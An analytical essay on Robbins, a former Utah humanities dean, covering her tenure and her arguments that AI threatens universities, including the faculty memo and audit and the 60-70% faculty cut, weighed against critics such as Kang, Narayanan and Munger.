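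Her weakest argument is that "cancellation is a state of mind." Her examples are Gates and the economist Larry Summers, who both came through public controversies. Both had the protection of tenure at Harvard and a worldwide reputation, which an adjunct in Savio's position would not have. Even so, Summers had resigned as Harvard's president in 2006 after a faculty revolt.

She also wrote that most of the academic freedom cases a dean sees are petty, citing professors who refuse to show subtitles or who resist rules on learning outcomes. She said such claims are "often the last refuge of the lethargic." By 2026 she was herself blaming learning outcomes for making colleges interchangeable, so some of the professors who resisted those rules may have been partly right.

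### The Middle East Center

Robbins had a chance to put these views into practice at Utah's Middle East Center. The university founded it in the 1960s, and it became one of the first National Resource Centers, which receive federal money to teach languages and study world regions. By the time she arrived, it had lost that status and several of its professors had retired. Its new director, the historian Chris Low, told The Daily Utah Chronicle (2024) that mismanaged funds were also to blame for the center's decline.

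Low reports in *Revival, Renewal, and Optimism* that he worked closely with Robbins on the recovery. The center wrote a five-year plan, brought in outside reviewers and gained three tenure-track professors and a postdoctoral fellow, whose subjects range from Arabic poetry to the Mongol Empire. It aims to compete for federal funding again by 2030. Robbins shares the credit with Low and with the departments that made the hires, including political science, which was outside her college.

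After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza began, the two of them were in daily contact. They held briefings on the history of the conflict for humanities faculty and staff who work with students, and they met with Jewish and Muslim student groups. They declined to comment on everything at once. Instead, the center invited Seth Anziska, a historian at University College London, to lecture and talk with small groups. Robbins told Deseret News (2024) that they had been "very intentional" about "staying out of the news."

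On April 29, 2024, about 300 people demonstrated at Utah, and some set up an encampment. Police cleared it that night and arrested 21 people. More than 200 faculty and staff members then asked the university to set aside a place where protesters could camp. Robbins said the conversation should not be about hate speech or free speech: "let's have smart speech."

This is a good motto for a research center, but it overlooks the distinction she had drawn at Stanford. The protesters were claiming a right to speak, and the First Amendment protects people who know nothing about the Middle East as fully as it protects Anziska. In fairness to Robbins, the decision about the tents was not hers to make as a humanities dean.

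### October 2024

On October 16, 2024, Robbins gave a talk on Charles Chesnutt's novel *The Marrow of Tradition* at a public evening event for the Great Books course, filling in for Stuart Culver, her predecessor as dean. Two days later, Utah's provost, Mitzi Montoya, accepted her resignation. Robbins had been dean for about two years and three months.

In her statement to the college, Montoya thanked Robbins for her commitment to its students, faculty and staff, and acknowledged that a change of leadership "can be disruptive." She named Wanda Pillow, a professor of gender studies and an associate dean, as acting dean from October 21. Pillow later became the permanent dean of Humanities and of the university's School for Cultural and Social Transformation, according to the University of Utah's *Wanda S. Pillow named Dean of College of Humanities*.

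Robbins returned to her tenured post in the English department, with the additional title of Special Advisor for Humanities Diplomacy. She has given the only public explanation for her mid-semester departure. She told the student paper that "the relationship of humans to AI is the pressing question for the humanities," and that she could best support her colleagues by concentrating on it.

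## Why did she turn to AI, and what does she argue?

Robbins resigned as dean in October 2024, saying she wanted to concentrate on AI. She had been publishing on the subject for well over a year, so the interest was real, though she may also have had other motives for leaving. She gives two reasons for her interest. As a literary scholar, she sees large language models changing the language "in front of our eyes." (A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) As a former administrator, she expects AI to upend how universities teach, grade and fund themselves. Her essays are about universities and expertise, not the technical safety of AI models.

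### The base of the pyramid

In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the *Chronicle of Higher Education* asked a group of academics how AI would change colleges. Robbins, then in her first year as dean at Utah, sent "17 Notes on Academic AI." She began by claiming that AI knows more than any one person, but that every person knows things AI does not. She pictured knowledge as a pyramid, with nearly all chatbot conversations at the base. She thought scholars were the best judges of what nobody knows yet, so she wanted colleges to worry less about whether students remember their reading and more about whether they read things AI has not. She also expected the written essay to stop being the default assignment.

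Robbins reprinted the notes in *Universities would prefer not to*, an August 2026 essay, and said she stood by them. The theory behind them, she explains there, is that whatever AI knows becomes a base of knowledge free to everyone, and a university's value is its distance above that base. Because the base keeps rising, a university that stands still loses value. The essay makes this clearer than the notes do, since in the notes the pyramid is still static.

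Robbins gives her past predictions a little too much credit. She writes that she "knew textbooks would falter," but adds that Pearson, the largest education publisher, had just lost about a sixth of its market value, so investors had seen it too. She also recalls predicting in 2024 that AI firms would join with universities to mine their private archives for discoveries. As an example of this coming true, she cites Harvard, which released a million public-domain books as training data with money from OpenAI and Microsoft. That is rather different from what she predicted, because Harvard gave the books away.

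### The last mile

In "AI and the Last Mile" (2024), Robbins borrowed a term from delivery logistics, where the last mile is the final stretch to the customer's door. She still uses it for the gap between the knowledge in an AI model and what people on the ground know. The essay was mostly about AI assistants in retail, and she says *Forbes* counted it among the top ten technology articles of the year. She later argued that universities should work in this gap.

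She applied the idea to teaching in "Last Mile Education: The Syllabus Doesn't Matter," which TaxProf Blog excerpted in November 2025. She argues that if students arrive having learned the basics from AI, the syllabus matters less than whether the professor can go further. Her example is a historian of the French Revolution who has read one village's parish records from 1789 in the archives. The historian can also tell students what Marat's bath smelled like and what the only known letter between Robespierre and Danton suggests about the two men.

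The parish records are a good example, because a model cannot have been trained on a document that nobody has put online. The other examples are weaker. Historians today know about the smell of Marat's bath only from books, and a model may well have been trained on the same ones. A professor seems closer to the past than a chatbot in large part because of how she talks about it, which may be worth paying for but isn't knowledge that AI lacks.

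### The memo, the audit and the cut

Robbins made her most drastic argument in February 2025, in "It's Later Than You Think," a short essay in Anecdotal Value. The essay starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Robbins set no technical threshold for AGI, but wrote that the AI of 2024 was a set of tools, and that the AGI systems "launching now" could reason and solve problems in every domain at or above human level.

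If that is so, she argues, the only defensible reason left for universities to stay open is that students can learn there from "faculty whose expertise surpasses current AI." She grants that the usual human benefits, such as mentoring and community, might be enough for "a four-year social networking summer camp." Marginal Revolution's *It's later than you think* reproduces the central passage, which sets out a procedure based on this argument.

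Professors each start by writing a memo that explains what they know that AGI does not, what they can offer beyond AGI, and which students would pay to learn it. Those who can't give concrete answers "have no place in the institution." Meanwhile, each dean audits the course catalog, asking what each course teaches that AGI cannot replicate. Robbins expects general education courses to fail this audit. If information is general enough to be called general education, she says, AGI can deliver it better than any human instructor.

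In Robbins's account, three kinds of faculty survive. Some do original research beyond what AGI can do. Some teach students to use advanced equipment or master difficult physical skills, in laboratories, engineering shops and studios. The rest work with sources that AI has not processed, such as untranslated manuscripts, or offer interpretations that it could not. Most lecture courses disappear, leaving research seminars, hands-on sessions and practical courses in which students test hypotheses that AGI has proposed. "This represents a 60-70% reduction in current faculty positions," she writes.

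She asserts that figure without deriving it. To derive it, she would need to estimate at least how many professors now do each of the three kinds of work and how much teaching consists of courses that would fail the audit, and she does neither. The figure is best read as a way of saying "most." It has spread anyway, and Kang was still asking her about it more than a year later.

The case against general education also relies too heavily on the word "general." Colleges call these courses general because everyone takes them, and a writing seminar or a first laboratory course does not mainly transfer information.

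The blogger who reposted the essay as *its later than you think* (2025) complained that her test could apply to anything less clever than AI, including parenting. The comparison is funny but not quite fair, because parents don't charge tuition. His better complaint is that she reduces college to knowledge transfer and leaves out growing up and learning to enjoy learning.

Robbins has since conceded part of this, perhaps without meaning to. In May 2026 she told Kang that the big flagship universities would stay much the same "because they have the football players," that her own university would be fine, and that people who could afford the college experience would keep paying for it. She can still argue that universities *ought* to sell expertise. But the forecast that most of them will fail depends on students no longer paying for everything else, and she no longer seems to expect that at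 the largest ones.

### Interchangeable professors

In the Kang interview, Robbins better explains how colleges became vulnerable. Almost 40 percent of students transfer at least once, she says, so courses at one college have to match courses at another. State systems help by prescribing learning outcomes. In Utah, the outcomes for a general education course in the humanities include analyzing "humanities artifacts according to humanities methodologies," which a student might show by writing an ordinary paper on a poem. Robbins says that over time this has made the first two years of college much the same everywhere, and that it no longer matters who teaches them, so AI might as well do it.

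This argument does not depend on AGI, or on any estimate of how many professors know more than a machine. One could check it by comparing syllabuses across colleges. The argument also explains why cheap AI threatens a standard introductory course at a regional public university more than it threatens a seminar.

As a remedy, she thinks professors should teach edge knowledge, meaning specialist knowledge at the limit of what anyone knows, because AI does not have it yet. Her own specialty is the African American sonnet. She reckons that perhaps three people alive know as much about it as she does, and she has spent a lot of time questioning language models to find the limits of their knowledge of it. In a class on the Harlem Renaissance, she might assign a student the obscure poet Marcus Christian, hoping for a paper that AI could not write.

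Kang pointed out that people still play chess although computers beat the best players long ago. He thought his daughter should learn the foundations of chemistry even if AI can explain them all, and asked how else she would recognize an edge. Robbins answered that in her ideal university a mentor would not have to teach Chemistry 101 and could move quickly to something new, perhaps 3-D-printing a material that nobody has printed before. Kang then recalled how unprepared he had been as a freshman for an upper-level religion course. Robbins replied that students will arrive with a different baseline, because they already get much of their course content from ChatGPT or Claude.

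Her answer doesn't show that students can do without the introductory course. They still have to learn the chemistry, and she is relying on them to do so with a chatbot. Some will, but she gives no evidence that most do, and students who use AI to avoid the work will reach the edge knowing very little.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more useful rule than Robbins's audit, which tests only whether a machine can perform a skill. In Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues' *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a *Chronicle* forum to which Robbins also contributed, he separates essential skills from incidental ones by what students need for the next thing they have to do. Elementary schools went on teaching arithmetic after the calculator arrived, but calculus courses let students use one.

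In her own contribution to the forum, "Your Job Is to Stay Ahead of AI," Robbins says that AI's greatest benefit to universities is to make professors "scholars and domain experts first, teachers second." Kids Prefer Cheese's *Bass-Ackwards*, a scornful reply to the *New Yorker* interview, puts teaching first. The blogger, who teaches public choice, doubts that he knows more about his subject than AI does and thinks it doesn't matter. He writes that "literally no one cares" whether Robbins knows more than AI about the African American sonnet. Students have stopped learning, he says, because AI can do their assignments and professors let it. He thinks a university should advertise that "you will actually be made to learn," and in his own courses he gives exams on paper in the classroom and counts attendance for 20 percent of the grade.

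Robbins replied cheerfully in the comments that she was not "hiding at the edges of knowledge" and wanted to show students that there is an edge and they can get there. I think the blogger has the stronger argument about what most undergraduates need, though neither has evidence about what students will pay for.

The interview's headline idea, "OnlyProfessors," came from a dinner Robbins had in Austin, Texas, in March 2026 with a group of very rich young technologists. They wondered why a credential should come from a university when it could come from a professor, and one of them named the idea after OnlyFans, the website where subscribers pay individual performers directly. Robbins told Kang it was "an alternative" if universities refuse to change, but she worried about where "the great middle of America" would go. She has reason to worry, since employers everywhere recognize a degree from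 a state university but would know very few professors by name.

### What Claude told her about civics

In *Anecdotal Value*, Robbins (2026) gives a fuller example of how she uses AI. In April 2026 she was preparing for a symposium at Ohio State University on the civics centers that state legislatures have set up at about a dozen public universities since 2017. She asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for background, and it found a founding document, a 2023 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The report argues for the centers on the grounds that existing departments had turned away from the basic questions of democratic life, such as what makes an economic order just and when a people should change its traditional laws.

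Robbins then asked where in the university scholars were already working on those questions. After several minutes Claude answered that they were doing so in African American Studies, at nearly every university in the country, and it matched the report's questions to scholarship in the field. She asked why the report had overlooked it. "The field is named for a people, not for its questions," Claude replied. Robbins agreed and said that Black Americans had never been able to treat a question like "can we rule ourselves?" as merely a seminar topic.

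The argument is good, and readers can check it against the books in her footnotes. But the title, "My AI thinks Civics is Black Studies," makes the model's answer sound more independent than it was. Robbins mentions that over the past year she had given Claude some of her own reading on the classical curriculum at historically Black colleges, which made it more likely to answer with something from her own field.

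The essay is awkward for her theory in another way. In 2025 she had argued that the university should keep a place for scholars whose interpretations surpass AI's analysis. Here the model supplied much of the interpretation, while the scholar asked good questions and recognized a good answer.

### The Post Office and the telephone

The title *Universities would prefer not to* comes from the refrain of Melville's Bartleby, a clerk who politely declines to do his work. Robbins compares universities with the Victorian Post Office, which had spent nearly £11 million nationalizing Britain's telegraph lines by the time the telephone appeared. In 1879 the Post Office's electrician, William Preece, who had a telephone at home, told a parliamentary committee that he did not expect the public to take to it, since Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys." By 1970, Robbins writes, only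 35 percent of British families had a telephone, compared with 90 percent of American families. Her notes cite a historian who disputes this account of delay, but her essay presents it without qualification.

She thinks universities have a similar monopoly on degrees and are using it in the same way. She calls them "a brake on AI progress" because they can slow everyone else's adjustment to AI. They cannot slow the development of the models, because industry builds them. Ten New York universities spent two years and $340 million to get about 400 of the chips that AI runs on, while Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 in 122 days.

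Her best evidence is a 2026 survey by the Digital Education Council of more than 45,000 students and faculty in 35 countries. Only 29 percent of students, and 17 percent of those in the United States and Canada, thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them in using AI. Nearly half the students in those two countries said that few or none of their assessments reflected the work they expected to do in an AI-enabled workplace. But support for banning AI across an institution was also higher in the United States and Canada than in any other region, among students as well as faculty, which makes it harder to blame the leaders alone.

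The Post Office comparison works for degrees but not very well for AI. The Post Office could keep telephones out of people's homes, whereas any student can open a chatbot. A mathematics professor commenting under Robbins's essay made a more basic objection, that the telephone replaced a menial task while AI replaces intelligence. Robbins had imagined a welcome packet telling new students that they know things AI does not. The professor answered that most people don't, and that his typical undergraduates will finish four years of mathematics unable to do anything that Claude cannot. His claim about most people is too sweeping, since everyone knows things about their own town and family that no model was trained on. But the objection is serious in mathematics, where students have no such local knowledge to use.

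The economist Arnold Kling quoted the "brake" passage in August 2026 and added that universities were far ahead of business in using the internet when he launched his website in 1994. One of his readers suggested that academics are less keen to promote the new AI because companies built it without inviting them to take part, whereas academics had helped to build the internet with government grants.

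Another reader of Kling's Substack challenged Robbins on three points. He argued that the federal government still spends about $30 billion a year on higher education. But Robbins had mentioned cuts to science, and as someone pointed out in reply, research funding is a separate and much larger sum. He also denied that universities were "founded to address a market failure," as she had written, because American colleges grew out of religious rivalry and local boosterism. He is probably right about the history, but her argument doesn't depend on it, since markets may still underpay for obscure scholarship. Finally, he objected to her description of universities as "responsible for forming the next generation of young people," because he thought there were plenty of other ways to do that. Robbins is right that many families send their children to university to become adults before they start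 a career, but this doesn't show that only a university can do the job.

### A standard that moves

The political scientist Kevin Munger makes the opposite forecast in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, though he does not mention Robbins. He expects universities to survive AI by reinventing themselves, as Oxford has done for centuries. If universities were only about information, he says, free online lecture courses would have replaced them a decade ago. This is a good reason to doubt Robbins's prediction of mass failure, but not a conclusive one, because AI can answer questions and write a student's paper, which a recorded lecture can't do.

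They also disagree about social science. Robbins told Kang that it is "already on its way out" because AI can do it. Munger replies, in effect, that AI lets amateurs do it badly. He cites a writer who used a survey to estimate how many people take the new weight-loss drugs, made several beginner's mistakes and got a preposterous result. The writer noticed, but subtler errors are harder to catch, and Munger wants trained methodologists to look for them. He also points to surveys and datasets that academics have kept going for decades and that few companies would have reason to maintain. Still, he thinks universities will keep their standing only if they can show an "epistemic advantage," which is close to what Robbins asks of each professor in the memo.

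Professors have to show an advantage over *current* AI, which keeps improving, so the percentage who can pass this test won't stay fixed for long. The mathematics professor who commented under Robbins's essay thought that PhD students could already do all their homework with ChatGPT and probably write papers with it too. He wondered whether he could do anything that AI would not match in a year or two. A professor in that position might write a defensible memo this year and need a new one the next.

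Knowledge of archival material, such as a parish record, looks safer from AI only while nobody has scanned it, and Robbins wants archives scanned. In the 2025 *Chronicle* forum she repeated her proposal, first made in 2024, that universities build private AI systems out of their own libraries and archives, and she predicted that the first to do so "will be ahead." That university might well be ahead of others, but its historians would have given the AI the material they said in their memos that it lacked.
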